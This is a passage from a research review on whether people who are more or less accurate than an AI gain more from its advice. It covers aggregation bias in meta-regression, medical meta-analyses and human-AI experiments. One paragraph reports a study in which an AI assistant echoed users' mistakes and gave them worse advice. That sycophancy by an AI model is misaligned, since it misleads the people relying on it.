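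Siegel, Koopmeiners and colleagues (2025), in *Examining covariate-specific treatment effects in individual participant data meta-analysis*, describe aggregation bias as confounding at the level of the trial. They point out that it can occur even when every trial is randomised, because nobody assigns patients to trials at random. *Consistent Bayesian meta-analysis on subgroup specific effects and interactions* (2025) lists factors that might vary with a trial's mix of patients, including geography, case severity and enrolment rules. Section 4 covered the equivalents in human-AI research.

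Siegel and colleagues demonstrated the bias with five simulated trials of a COVID-19 treatment, each with 100,000 patients. Within each trial, the treatment worked equally well for patients with and without antibodies to the virus. But the share of patients with antibodies ranged from 10% to 70%, and the treatment was less effective in the trials where that share was high, as could happen if the virus mutated while immunity spread. Combining comparisons within and between trials made antibodies appear to reduce the benefit. The estimated interaction, which is the difference in the treatment's effect between patients with and without antibodies, was 0.19 on the log-odds scale (95% interval 0.16 to 0.23). With only comparisons within trials, the estimate was −0.03 (−0.07 to 0.01).

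The bias disappeared when the researchers removed its cause by giving every trial the same share of patients with antibodies. Both kinds of analysis then gave 0.01. When they added a real interaction but no confounding, both gave −0.23. So a study-level slope can be right about individuals, but it is hard to know when it is.

The relation within studies also has to be roughly a straight line. Suppose people gain 10 points from an AI that is as accurate as they are, and half a point less for every point of difference in either direction. If everyone in a study scores 75% and so does the AI, the average gain is 10 points. If half the participants score 65% and half score 85%, their average accuracy is still 75%, but the average gain is only 5 points. Several of the explanations in Section 5 predict a similar peak in gains, so average accuracy might not be enough to predict even the average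 gain.

Published averages can't show whether these conditions hold. Petkova, Tarpey and colleagues (2013) proved this in *Interpreting Meta-Regression* for linear models with a continuous predictor and outcome. Many analysts had considered this case less problematic. They add that better estimation methods don't help, because the mistake is in the interpretation. A meta-regression can estimate the slope across studies perfectly and still give no indication of the slope within them.

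### What varies between human-AI studies

Relative accuracy depends on both the person's accuracy and the AI's. Within a study, the AI is usually the same for everyone, so participants differ in relative accuracy only because they differ in skill (or luck). Across studies, the people, the AI and the task all change at once.

Suppose people score 70% unaided in two experiments. The AI scores 60% in one and 80% in the other, and people gain 2 and 8 points respectively. As the human lead goes from −10 to +10, the gain falls by 6 points, a slope of −0.3. But people are equally accurate in both experiments, so the slope comes entirely from the difference between the AIs and can't show whether more accurate people gain less. Entering H and A as separate predictors, as Section 3 suggested, would avoid this confusion.

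Even H alone means different things within a study and between studies. Participants in one study normally face similar items, so one who scores 80% is probably better at the task than one who scores 60%. But a study in which people average 60% may just have harder items than one in which they average 80%. In the experiment by Cabrera and colleagues (Section 2), the human lead went from −18 points on hotel reviews to +8 on bird photographs, although the same kind of people took part. A meta-regression would correctly treat this as a difference in human accuracy, but we can't learn from it how skilled and unskilled people differ.

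A large minority of participants in an "AI better" experiment (Section 1) can outperform the AI. If unaided scores follow a normal distribution with an average of 70% and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, about 31% of participants score above an AI that is right 75% of the time.

### From people to decisions

Conclusions about reliance require a second inference, from the person to the individual decision, because people can use the AI differently and end up with the same score (Section 1).

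Suppose only the AI is right on 20% of items and only the person is right on 10%. Someone who accepts a fifth of the AI's good corrections and none of its bad ones is 4 percentage points more accurate than they would be alone. Someone who accepts 60% of the good corrections and 80% of the bad ones gains 12 points and loses 8, for the same net gain. The first person is cautious but can tell good advice from bad. The second is more likely to follow the AI when it is wrong than when it is right, and gains only because good corrections are twice as common as bad ones.

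Robinson's problem applies here too, because H, A and T are totals, like the percentages for a region. The helpful and harmful switch rates depend on how the answers combine on each item, and the totals don't include that information.

Relations can also reverse at this step. Less accurate people might follow the AI more often than accurate people do, while each person follows it less on the items they find hardest, perhaps because they can't understand its reasoning. A researcher with only one reliance score per person would mistakenly conclude that people follow the AI more when they are likely to be wrong.

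Malone suggests that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. This inference involves both steps, because it goes from averages for experiments to a claim about how individuals judge single pieces of advice. Testing it requires the records of individual decisions described in Section 5.

### Cases from medicine

Medical researchers often want to know which patients benefit most from a treatment, so they have compared the two kinds of evidence many times. The results show that study averages are unreliable for this purpose, though dramatic reversals like Robinson's are not typical.

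*Individual patient- versus group-level data meta-regressions for the investigation of treatment effect* (Berlin, Santanna and colleagues, 2002) analysed both published averages and patient records from five randomised trials with 628 kidney-transplant patients. The trials tested a therapy that suppresses the immune system around the time of the transplant, and the outcome was failure of the new kidney within five years. The patient records showed that the therapy worked significantly better in people who already had elevated levels of antibodies against potential donors' tissue, about 15% of patients. Weighted regression on the five trials, logistic regression that counted all 628 patients, and a Bayesian model all failed to detect this difference from the group-level data.

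If the share of patients with elevated antibodies ranged from 10% to 20% across the trials, and the therapy reduced their risk of failure by 30 percentage points more than it reduced other patients' risk, the trials' overall effects would differ by only 3 points. Chance differences between five small trials would hide this difference. Counting all 628 patients wouldn't help, because the analysis would still have only five different values for the share with antibodies.

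*A comparison of summary patient-level covariates in meta-regression with individual patient data* (2002) found the same weakness in simulations. The researchers simulated 27 situations 1,000 times each, varying the size of the treatment effect in different risk groups, the size of the trials and the number of trials. Meta-regression was far less likely than an analysis of patient data to detect a real difference between risk groups, and the two methods' estimates agreed poorly. Meta-regression detected the differences with any consistency only when there were many large trials. The 2024 meta-analysis has many experiments, but most are small by the standards of medical trials.

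Besides missing real relations between people because of low power, analysts can see relations that aren't there because of confounding. Research on antidepressants may contain an example. *Initial Severity and Antidepressant Benefits* (Kirsch, Deacon and colleagues, 2008) analysed trials that drug companies had submitted to the US Food and Drug Administration. The drugs' advantage over placebo was larger in trials whose patients were more severely depressed on average. Many people took this to mean that antidepressants do little for patients with milder depression. *Effectiveness of antidepressants*, a critique of that analysis, objected that a trial with an average severity score of 28 might include patients with scores of 17, 27, 32 and 36, and that the benefit could fall with patients' severity within a trial even if it rose with average severity across trials.

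Later researchers obtained individual patients' scores. *Initial severity of major depression and efficacy of new generation antidepressants*, by Furukawa, Maruo and colleagues, reviews four analyses of such scores. The two smaller analyses, with 329 and 718 patients, found that more severely depressed patients benefited more, but the two larger ones, with 8,477 and 10,737, did not. In the largest, the researchers analyzed trial averages and patients' scores separately, and the interaction between initial severity and treatment was statistically significant only with the averages.

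Furukawa and colleagues then analysed six Japanese trials with 2,464 patients and again found no significant interaction. The drugs' estimated advantage grew by 0.04 points for each extra point of initial severity (95% interval from a decline of 0.08 to a growth of 0.16). If two patients differed by 10 points in initial severity, the expected benefit for the more severely ill patient could be anywhere from 0.8 points smaller to 1.6 points larger. This is good evidence against a large relation among patients like these, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one, and the trials did not include the most severely ill patients.

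One of the smaller analyses, with 718 patients, also shows why patient records are not enough on their own. It included a trial of minor depression, whose patients had much lower initial scores. Furukawa and colleagues say this group is known not to respond to the drugs. That trial alone could have created an apparent relation between severity and benefit across the pooled patients.

Three other meta-analyses of patient records let us directly compare mixed and within-study estimates. In *Individual participant data meta-analysis to examine interactions between treatment effect and participant-level*, Riley, Debray and colleagues (2020) asked whether the effect of blood-pressure drugs varies with age. In *One-stage individual participant data meta-analysis models*, Hua, Burke and colleagues (2016) asked the same about epilepsy treatment. Siegel and colleagues asked whether antibody treatments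 for COVID-19 worked better in patients without antibodies of their own.

| Interaction | Mixed levels (95% interval) | Within studies only (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Blood-pressure drugs and age, ten trials | −0.079 (−0.14 to −0.02) | −0.036 (−0.19 to 0.12) |
| Epilepsy treatment and age, five trials | −0.011 (−0.019 to −0.003) | −0.007 (−0.019 to 0.005) |
| COVID-19 treatment and antibodies, five trials | 1.18 (1.01 to 1.39) | 1.19 (1.01 to 1.39) |

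(The first row is in millimetres of mercury per year of age and the second in log hazard ratio per year, so zero means no interaction. The third is a ratio, so 1 means no interaction.)

In the first two cases, mixing the levels made an uncertain result larger and statistically significant. The mixed estimate could still be right in both cases, because it lies well inside the within-study interval. But the extra confidence came from comparisons between trials, which are open to confounding. In the COVID-19 trials, the methods gave almost the same result, and the researchers reasonably concluded that confounding between trials did not cause the interaction.

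Many published analyses are exposed to the problem. In *Most published meta-regression analyses based on aggregate data suffer from methodological pitfalls*, Geissbühler, Hincapié and colleagues (2021) examined 81 meta-analyses from 2002 and 2012 that included a meta-regression. They classed 53 (65%) as susceptible to the ecological fallacy. They classed 57 (70%) as having at least one of three flaws: susceptibility to the ecological fallacy, too many predictors for the number of studies, or relating an effect to the baseline it was calculated from (the problem in Section 3). Only two of the 57 discussed these limitations openly.

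Geissbühler and colleagues' 65% includes every meta-regression that used an average patient characteristic, whether or not its conclusion was wrong. But access to raw data hasn't made researchers much more careful. Siegel and colleagues cite a review of 100 meta-analyses that had individual participant data, and only 15% of them reported separating the two levels.

### Separating the slopes

We can separate the slopes in a few simple steps if we have data on each participant. For person i in study j, let gᵢⱼ be their gain from the AI and xᵢⱼ their unaided accuracy minus the AI's.

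1. Calculate the average of x in each study, x̄ⱼ.
2. Subtract it from each participant's value. The result, xᵢⱼ − x̄ⱼ, is how far that person is above or below the average for their own study. Statisticians call this centring.
3. Use the centred value and the study average as two separate predictors:

gᵢⱼ = c + β_W(xᵢⱼ − x̄ⱼ) + β_A x̄ⱼ + uⱼ + eᵢⱼ

Here β_W is the within-study slope, β_A is the across-study slope, c is a constant, uⱼ is everything else about study j that raises or lowers gains, and eᵢⱼ is individual variation. The centred values average zero in every study, so they are unrelated to anything that differs between studies. β_W therefore depends only on comparisons between people in the same study.

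In the example, the study averages are −10, 0 and +10, and each participant is 5 points above or below the average for their study. The equation fits all six people exactly with

g = 5 − 0.4(x − x̄) + 0.3x̄.

For the less accurate person in study 1, the predicted gain is 5 + 2 − 3 = 4. For the more accurate person in study 3, it is 5 − 2 + 3 = 6.

The alternative is a two-stage analysis. The first stage fits a line to the participants in each study separately and keeps only the slope and its standard error. The second stage pools the slopes as in any other meta-analysis. In the example, all three slopes are −0.4, so the pooled slope is −0.4 whatever the weights. Real studies need many more than two participants to estimate the standard errors. The true slopes seem likely to differ between studies when the tasks range from X-rays to hotel reviews, and a random-effects model can allow for this.

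Both methods usually give nearly the same answer. When Riley and colleagues tested whether blood-pressure drugs work differently in men and women, both methods gave a difference of 0.77 mmHg. Pooling the results for men and women separately and then subtracting gave 1.57 mmHg, because the share of men varied from 23% to 70% between trials.

These equations assume that each participant has a gain, which requires the same person to work both with and without the AI. If researchers assign people to one condition or the other, they never see both scores for anyone. They can still estimate β_W if they measure everyone's skill, sᵢⱼ, beforehand:

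yᵢⱼ = αⱼ + λⱼsᵢⱼ + θⱼtᵢⱼ + β_W tᵢⱼ(sᵢⱼ − s̄ⱼ) + eᵢⱼ

The score is y, and t is 1 for people who have the AI and 0 for people who don't. Each study has its own α (the starting level), λ (the relation between skill and unaided score) and θ (the AI's effect on a person of average skill). β_W measures how much the AI changes the relation between skill and score. If unaided scores rise by 1 point for each point of skill, and scores with the AI rise by 0.6, as in the example, β_W is −0.4.

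According to Riley and colleagues, a single trial typically needs at least four times as many participants to detect such an interaction as to detect the treatment's overall effect. A human-AI experiment large enough to show that people benefit on average may therefore be far too small to show who benefits more. This is the main reason to pool slopes from many experiments. Ignoring comparisons between studies makes the estimate even less precise. Siegel and colleagues suggest fitting the model with and without these comparisons, and investigating further only if the estimates differ enough to matter.

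A research team that doesn't share its raw data can run the first stage itself and publish the slope with its standard error, which is enough for the second stage. A cruder option is to report average gains separately for participants who are more accurate and less accurate than the AI. *Methods for Integrating Trials and Non-Experimental Data to Examine Treatment Effect Heterogeneity* (2023) notes that published summaries avoid aggregation bias if every paper reports results for all the necessary subgroups, which is rare. The analyst would have to compare the subgroups within each study before pooling, for the reason shown in the worked example. Splitting people into two groups also loses information. In a meta-analysis of weight gain in pregnancy that Riley and colleagues describe, splitting body mass index into two categories was equivalent to throwing away about a third of the data.

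A within-study slope is still an observational result, because nobody assigns participants their skill. *Use of multiple covariates in assessing treatment-effect modifiers* gives the example of a cancer drug that works only once the disease has spread. If older patients are more likely to have advanced disease, the drug will appear to work better in older people within every trial. Similarly, the most accurate participants in a human-AI experiment may also be the most confident or the most familiar with such software. Centring does not correct this confounding or the error in each person's measured accuracy (see Section 7 for the latter).

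### Questions that study averages can answer

Averages are suitable for questions about studies. *Individual Participant Data (IPD) Meta-analyses of Randomised Controlled Trials*, a set of guidelines, describes meta-regression as a reasonable way to test whether effects vary with features of the trial, such as the dose of a drug or how long patients take it. The equivalents in human-AI research include the type of task, the kind of AI and whether participants receive feedback. The AI's accuracy is another, in experiments where everyone uses the same AI.

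The 2024 averages can also help an organization decide which AI deployments to test first. For example, a hospital with five possible uses for AI and money to test two could measure how accurate its staff and the AI are on each task, then compare the results with those averages. If the hospital wants staff and AI together to outperform either alone, tasks on which the staff are more accurate than the AI are the better candidates. If a clinician has to make the decision anyway and the aim is to help them make it more accurately, tasks on which the AI is more accurate look at least as promising. The hospital can do this without knowing why the pattern exists or whether it holds for individual clinicians, but its projects do need to resemble the experiments in the meta-analysis. Because there are many exceptions to the averages, the hospital should use them only to choose what to test.

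The 2024 pattern doesn't imply that a hospital could turn a loss into synergy in an existing deployment by replacing its AI with a less accurate one, even if the change moved the deployment into the group where people alone outperform the AI alone. To predict the effect of the replacement, the hospital would need to know what happens when the accuracy gap changes and everything else stays the same.

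Choosing between deployments based on a relation among individuals would also be a mistake. *Eight characteristics of rigorous multilevel implementation research* calls this the atomistic fallacy, the reverse of the ecological fallacy. In the worked example, someone who knew only that less accurate people gain more within a study might introduce the AI at a site like study 1, where the staff are least accurate. Staff there would gain 2 points on average, whereas staff at a site like study 3 would gain 8. If the site like study 3 had only one licence for the AI, it should go to the person who scores 80% unaided and would gain 10 points, rather than the one who scores 90% and would gain 6.

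## Do people who are more accurate than the AI gain more from it?

People who are more accurate than the AI mostly don't gain more from it, if gain means improvement over their own unaided work. When people of different skill work with the same AI, the less accurate ones usually improve more. The more accurate ones still finish with higher scores, so they also do better relative to the AI, since everyone is compared with the same one. Few participants were more accurate than the AI when working alone, so the evidence is better for weak and average users than for people who are clearly more accurate than it.

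### Why low scorers can seem to gain most

Luck can make people who score higher without the AI appear to gain less from it, even when everyone gains the same amount. For example, if everyone in a study has a true accuracy of 70% alone and 75% with the AI, everyone gains 5 points. On a 20-item test, luck alone gives unaided scores a standard deviation of about 10 points, so one person might score 80% and another 60%. Both can expect about 75% with the AI, so the first appears to lose 5 points and the second to gain 15. The gain therefore appears to fall by one point for every extra point of unaided accuracy.

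This problem, described for whole studies in Section 3, is much worse for individuals because one person's score on 20 items is far noisier than an average over many people.

The remedy is to measure unaided accuracy on two separate sets of items, one to decide who is skilled and the other to calculate the gain. In the example, both people can expect 70% on the second set, so both appear to gain 5 points. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, call this split sampling and derive the size of the bias it removes. Let β be the true change in gain for each extra point of unaided accuracy, and r the share of the variation in measured accuracy that reflects real differences between people. The slope that a researcher can expect to find is then

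- rβ − (1 − r) if the same unaided items measure both skill and gain
- rβ if separate items measure them.

When r is 0.5 and there is no true relation, the first method gives a slope of −0.5 and the second gives zero. The second method still understates a real relation, but dividing its slope by r corrects this. Alternatively, a hierarchical model estimates everyone's true accuracy and gain together, and pulls noisy individual scores towards the group average.

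In data from 140 radiologists, Yu and colleagues found that the relation between unaided error and improvement from AI depended on whether they measured both on the same cases. When they did, each extra point of unaided error was associated with about 0.31 points more improvement (p < 0.001). When they used separate cases, the relation was no longer statistically significant.

### Radiologists reading chest X-rays

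*Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) provides the newest estimate, from a larger sample of the same experiment. In this sample, 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 patients, with and without an AI's predictions. For each X-ray, they gave the probability of various findings, such as a collapsed lung, and the AI gave probabilities for 15 of them. Definitive diagnoses were not available, so the average opinion of five expert radiologists served as the right answer. Martin measured each radiologist's unaided accuracy on all the cases they read without the AI, except the one used to calculate the gain.

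On average, the AI raised radiologists' accuracy only slightly, from 90.1% to 90.6%. Radiologists who were one standard deviation more accurate than average gained 0.34 percentage points less than the average radiologist (p = 0.052). If this relationship is linear, a radiologist one standard deviation below average gains about 0.9 points, and one who is one standard deviation above average gains about 0.2.

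Martin then added calibration, meaning how closely a radiologist's average confidence matches their accuracy. An extra standard deviation of accuracy was associated with 0.69 points less gain among equally calibrated radiologists (p = 0.005), and an extra standard deviation of calibration with 0.49 points more gain among equally accurate ones (p = 0.026). The more accurate radiologists also tended to be better calibrated (the coefficients imply a correlation of about 0.7), so the two associations partly cancel. For a hospital that knew only its radiologists' accuracy, the relevant estimate would be the earlier 0.34 points, which is uncertain.

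Yu and colleagues had concluded in 2024 that weaker radiologists do not consistently benefit more. Their results are closer to Martin's than the two papers' conclusions suggest, because their estimate also pointed towards larger gains for weaker radiologists but was too imprecise to be significant. When Martin repeated the analysis with calibration on 140 radiologists, to try to match the earlier sample, more accurate radiologists still tended to gain less, but the relationship was no longer significant (p = 0.195). Martin also measures performance differently, by counting right and wrong answers, whereas Yu and colleagues mainly measure how far each stated probability was from the experts' average. Years of experience, specialising in chest radiology and previous use of AI tools did not predict who benefited.

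Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, compare the AI with 227 radiologists using the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen X-ray with a finding gets a higher probability than one without it. On two broad categories of finding, the AI's AUC was 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. About 50 radiologists therefore did better than the AI, but the slopes above are for all the radiologists and don't isolate that group.

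### Guessing ages and finding blocked blood vessels

The radiologists gained only half a point on average, which left little room for their gains to differ. *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI* (Caplin, Deming and colleagues, 2024), whose method Martin adapted, found much larger gains. Its 732 online participants looked at 160 photographs and gave the probability that the person shown was over 21. Of these participants, 493 were randomly chosen to see an AI's estimate for half of the photographs. The researchers measured skill on the other half, which avoids the trap. The AI was more accurate than about 94% of unaided people.

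Access to the AI raised accuracy by 6.9 points, from an unaided average of 65.5%. The gain was 1.6 points smaller for each extra standard deviation of skill. Skilled people still kept most of their lead, since an extra standard deviation of skill added about 4.1 points to accuracy without the AI and 2.5 points with it. The gain was therefore about 0.4 points smaller for each extra point of unaided accuracy (1.6 divided by 4.1). Chance error in the skill measure doesn't distort this ratio, because it shrinks both numbers in the same proportion.

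We would expect a slope of −0.4 if everyone gave the AI about 40% of the weight. In the formula from Section 5, T = (1 − m)·H + m·A + bonus, the gain T − H falls by m for each extra point of H if the bonus stays the same. Less accurate people would then gain more simply because the AI is further ahead of them.

An older and smaller experiment included some people who were much more accurate than the AI. Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity*, recruited 58 players of Stall Catchers, a citizen-science game in which volunteers judge whether blood vessels in videos of mouse brains are flowing or blocked. The simulated AI was right on exactly 75% of videos. It came in three versions with different kinds of error, which the table combines. Participants first worked alone, on 20 practice videos and then 40 main ones. They then practised with the AI and judged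 40 more videos with its recommendations. The researchers sorted them into three groups by their scores on the 40 main videos they had judged alone.

| Group | People | Practice round, alone | Main round, alone | With the AI | Gain over main round | Gain over practice round | Score minus the AI's 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 16 | 53% | 51% | 67% | +16 | +14 | −8 |
| Middle | 33 | 68% | 68% | 74% | +6 | +6 | −1 |
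| High | 9 | 83% | 88% | 88% | 0 | +5 | +13 |

Inkpen and colleagues report a correlation of −0.59 between unaided accuracy and gain, but they calculated both from the main round. The practice round offers a rough check because it wasn't used to form the groups, and participants as a whole scored about the same in both rounds. Against that baseline, the low group still gains most, but the high group's apparent lack of benefit could be partly due to luck in the round that qualified them as high performers. With nine people, neither 0 nor +5 is a reliable estimate of the high group's gain.

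Inkpen and colleagues also emphasise that the middle group varied most, with 20 people improving and 11 getting worse. Much of this could be chance too, because each round had 40 videos. Even if everyone in the group truly gained 6 points, roughly 8 of the 33 would score lower with the AI.

Synergy was −8 points for the low group, −1 for the middle group, and between 0 and +5 for the high group. So the pattern found across studies also appears among people doing one task with equally accurate AIs. As in the meta-analysis, the people with the worst synergy had the largest gains over their unaided work.

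If the gain falls by 0.4 points for each point of unaided accuracy, synergy should peak among people about as accurate as the AI, as it does with fixed switch rates (Section 5), and be lower among people who are much more accurate than the AI. Nine high performers are too few to test this prediction.

### Chatbots, where the AI is not quite the same for everyone

In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2025) studied 667 people who solved reasoning problems with and without a chatbot. They estimated two abilities for each person, one for working alone and one for working with the AI. To do this, they used a Bayesian version of item response theory, which estimates each person's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers.

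GPT-4o raised performance by 29 percentage points, and the weaker Llama-3.1-8B raised it by 23. Riedl and Weidmann found that people with lower ability gained the most, while those with higher ability still did best overall, as in the image experiments. Both models date from 2024, and current ones are much stronger, so fewer people would now be more accurate than the AI on problems like these.

An image classifier gives everyone the same prediction for the same picture, but a chatbot's answer depends on what the user writes. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026), people ranked items for a survival scenario, consulted an AI assistant and then gave a final ranking. Those whose first ranking was more accurate got better advice (p = 0.008). The assistant's advice was worse when it repeated more of the user's mistakes.

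A more accurate person may therefore get more accurate advice from the same chatbot. This would work against the tendency for weaker people to gain more. It also complicates the idea of relative accuracy for chatbots, because a chatbot answering the questions alone may be more accurate than the advice a weak user gets from it, and perhaps less accurate than the advice a strong user gets.

### Do better performers choose better when to follow the AI?

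If Malone is right that people who are better at a task also know better when to trust the AI, more accurate people should have a wider gap between their rate of helpful switches (a) and their rate of harmful switches (b).

Inkpen and colleagues conclude that their most proficient users could generally tell when to follow the AI. But the group averages don't require them to be any better at this than the others. Suppose everyone has the switch rates from Section 5 (a = 0.5 and b = 0.2), and human and AI errors are independent. A person who is 88% accurate alone would then gain 4.5 points from good advice and lose 4.4 from bad advice, and so stay at 88%. The full comparison is:

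| Group | Alone, main round | Predicted with the AI | Actual with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 51% | 67% | 67% |
| Middle | 68% | 77% | 74% |
| High | 88% | 88% | 88% |

If we assume the same habits for all three groups, the predictions are within 3 points of each group's result. If we start from the practice scores instead, the prediction for the high group is 85%, so the strongest performers may have used slightly better judgment, but that difference is also about 3 points, in a group of nine. The independence assumption is rough too, so the fit shows only that these averages can be explained without a difference in selectivity.

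Caplin and colleagues come closer to measuring a and b, though they split people by confidence, not by skill. They repeated their analysis separately for photographs the AI got right and those it got wrong. Less confident people were at a relative disadvantage when the AI was wrong, and the reverse was true when it was right. This suggests that confidence lowers both switch rates, so confident people follow less of the AI's advice, good or bad, without necessarily being more selective.

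About 80% of participants overestimated their own accuracy, and average confidence exceeded average accuracy by 10.6 points. The least skilled people were among the worst calibrated, so many of those with the most to gain were also inclined to reject good advice. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju had already argued in *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) that an illusion of competence can keep people from relying on AI appropriately. They connected this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of people with little skill to overrate themselves.

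Caplin and colleagues estimate the effect of this overconfidence. The AI narrowed the gap in predicted accuracy between people at the 25th and 75th percentiles by 34%. Their model implies that the gap would have narrowed by 61% if everyone had been perfectly calibrated. This is a projection from differences between people, because the experiment didn't change anybody's calibration.

Calibration in this sense also differs from the metacognitive sensitivity (Section 5) that Malone's suggestion requires. Someone who is 75% confident in every answer and right on 75% of them is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which answers are wrong. They would know how much to rely on the AI overall, but couldn't use their confidence to decide when to rely on it. Neither Caplin and colleagues nor Martin relates metacognitive sensitivity to gains from the AI.

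Some evidence suggests that people use their confidence on individual items to decide whether to accept the AI's answer. Caplin and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Tejeda and others, which inferred from a statistical model that people are more likely to accept the answer when they are unsure and the AI is very confident.

The radiologists seem to have used the AI's predictions less well. Agarwal and colleagues found that when radiologists could see the predictions, their stated probabilities moved 18% closer to the AI's but became no more accurate on average. The predictions helped when the radiologist's unaided estimate was uncertain and hurt when the radiologist had been confident that a finding was absent.

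The problem described at the start of this section may partly explain that last result, because Agarwal and colleagues group cases by the unaided estimate and measure the change from it. Radiologists who are confident that a finding is absent are usually right, so a second reading would tend to be slightly worse even without an AI, while an uncertain estimate has more room to improve. A second result avoids this problem because it groups cases by the AI's prediction. Radiologists did better when the AI was confident that a finding was absent and worse when the AI was uncertain. In the same data, Yu and colleagues found a similar pattern for large AI errors. When the AI's probability was more than 80 points from the experts' average, the radiologists' error rose by about 17 points with AI assistance, though such cases were rare.

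Agarwal and colleagues explain the lack of improvement with a model of how radiologists update their estimates. In the version that fits best, radiologists give the AI too little weight and also show correlation neglect (Section 5), treating its prediction as independent of their own reading even though both come partly from the same X-ray. Giving the AI too little weight would not by itself make them worse off, because they would still move in the right direction, but correlation neglect can. Accurate radiologists could make this mistake as easily as inaccurate ones.

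Riedl and Weidmann's results also suggest that skill at a task and skill at working with an AI are different. A model with two separate abilities predicted people's answers better than a model with one. According to *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026), the difference in predictive accuracy was about five times its standard error. Riedl and Weidmann found that theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else knows or thinks, predicted how well people did with the AI but not how well they did alone. The two abilities could still be correlated, so people who do well alone might also do somewhat better with an AI on average. But a solo test would be an imperfect way to identify people who use a chatbot well.

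How well people judge when to follow the AI may also depend on what the task lets them learn. In their reanalysis of the 2024 meta-analysis, Berger and colleagues examined three published datasets that record each decision in order. Participants moved towards a better-performing AI over the course of the experiment only when they had informative signals to learn from. Poor reliance may therefore be partly a product of experiments that give people no way to find out who is right. However, this evidence comes from only three datasets, and Berger and colleagues did not compare more and less accurate participants.

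### Few datasets record individuals

Researchers could answer several of these questions by reanalyzing existing data, if they could get it. Berger and colleagues note that little data on individual participants and decisions is public. Only some of the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis share their data openly, and fewer include enough to reconstruct the order of each person's choices. Of the ten papers with feedback, three reported results by trial. Berger and colleagues want to do a meta-analysis of individual participants' data, but say it would need a new search limited to studies with open data.

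Two large public datasets are exceptions. Data from the radiology experiment are available as Collab-CXR, which several papers have been able to analyse, so their results aren't independent confirmations of each other. *ChatBench* (Chang, 2025) provides about 144,000 answers and 7,336 conversations covering 396 questions, with results for users alone, two language models alone, and users with the models.

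Researchers could use Collab-CXR to test selectivity directly. In two of its three designs, 68 radiologists judged the same 50 or 60 cases with and without the AI, on 15 findings per case. A researcher could estimate a and b for each radiologist and compare the gap between a and b with the radiologist's accuracy on other cases. The estimates would need care because a radiologist who rereads an X-ray after two weeks may change an answer for reasons unrelated to the AI.

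Most experiments have too few trials to estimate the gap between a and b precisely for each participant, even if all their data are published. The median in the 2024 meta-analysis was 30 trials. If only the AI is right on 20% of them and only the person on 10%, each participant has six chances to make a helpful switch and three to make a harmful one. For someone with a = 0.5 and b = 0.2, the gap of 0.3 would have a standard error of about 0.3. A hierarchical model could still estimate how the gap varies with skill by combining data from many participants. With several datasets, centring (Section 6) would keep differences between studies out of that estimate.

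## What happens when the accuracy gap or the way of combining answers is changed?

Researchers can't assign people a skill level, but they can choose the task, the AI, and the rule for combining the human and AI answers. A few experiments vary one of these while holding much else constant.

### One AI score, three tasks

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, randomly assigned 225 crowdworkers to spot fake hotel reviews, identify birds or classify satellite images. Each person judged 30 items. One group worked alone, a second saw an AI's answers, and a third also saw a note about the AI's accuracy whenever an item was of a type the AI did badly on, such as two similar species of woodpecker.

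The researchers simulated an AI that got 22 of the 30 items right (73%) on every task, though they told participants it was 90% accurate. It made seven of its eight mistakes on the ten items of the difficult types. The table includes the two tasks from Section 2 and adds the satellite image task.

| Task | People alone | AI | Human lead | People with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews | 55 | 73 | −18 | 69 (4 below the AI) |
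| Birds | 81 | 73 | +8 | 90 (9 above people alone) |
| Satellite images | about 90 | 73 | about +17 | no significant difference from people alone |

People had their largest lead over the AI on the satellite images, where the AI made no detectable difference. Cabrera and colleagues think people were already so accurate that a weaker AI had little to add. If switch rates are fixed (Section 5), gains should also disappear when people are this far ahead. With about 25 people per group, the experiment was too small to distinguish between these explanations or to rule out a modest gain or loss.

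The team scores of 69% and 90% appear to come from the group that saw the notes. Cabrera and colleagues estimate that this group outscored unaided people by 6 to 22 points on reviews and 0 to 16 on birds (95% intervals). The midpoints, 14 and 8, are close to the differences in the table. So in the best-known example of synergy with a weaker AI, people had apparently been warned where the AI fails. Without the notes, the AI's answers did not significantly raise overall accuracy on any task, and they made people less accurate on the woodpeckers than they were alone.

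Participants were randomly assigned, so differences between them are unlikely to explain the contrast between reviews and birds. But the tasks differed in many ways besides relative accuracy. The reviews were text with two possible answers, and the birds were pictures with ten. Guessing would give 50% on the reviews and 10% on the birds, so unaided people were barely better than chance on the reviews, at 55%, but far better than chance on the birds, at 81%. The tasks also differed in whether people could correct the AI once they suspected it was wrong. Unaided people could tell the woodpeckers apart fairly well, but they had no comparable skill with short reviews or reviews full of exclamation marks, the two types that the AI got wrong most often.

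Even so, participants could have beaten the AI on the reviews without any skill at judging them. The notes gave the AI's accuracy as 40% on one difficult type and 20% on the other. Each review had only two possible answers, so choosing the opposite of the AI's answer would have been right 60% and 80% of the time. Following the AI on the other 20 reviews and contradicting it on these ten would have scored 26 out of 30, or 87%. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that people didn't know whether to override the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong.

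On the reviews, accuracy in the group with notes rose by about 0.6 percentage points with each item (p = 0.020). If the average was 69%, the fitted line ends at about 78%, above the AI's 73%. A straight line through 30 noisy data points is weak evidence, but in a longer session participants might have learned to achieve synergy instead of a loss.

### Changing the AI and keeping the task

A cleaner test of relative accuracy keeps the task the same and randomly assigns people to AIs of different accuracy. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) includes one such comparison in an experiment on AI confidence. The 110 participants watched three-second animations of coloured dots and judged which of four colours was most common. In each of 100 trials, they gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, had the chance to change their own answer, and then learned the correct one.

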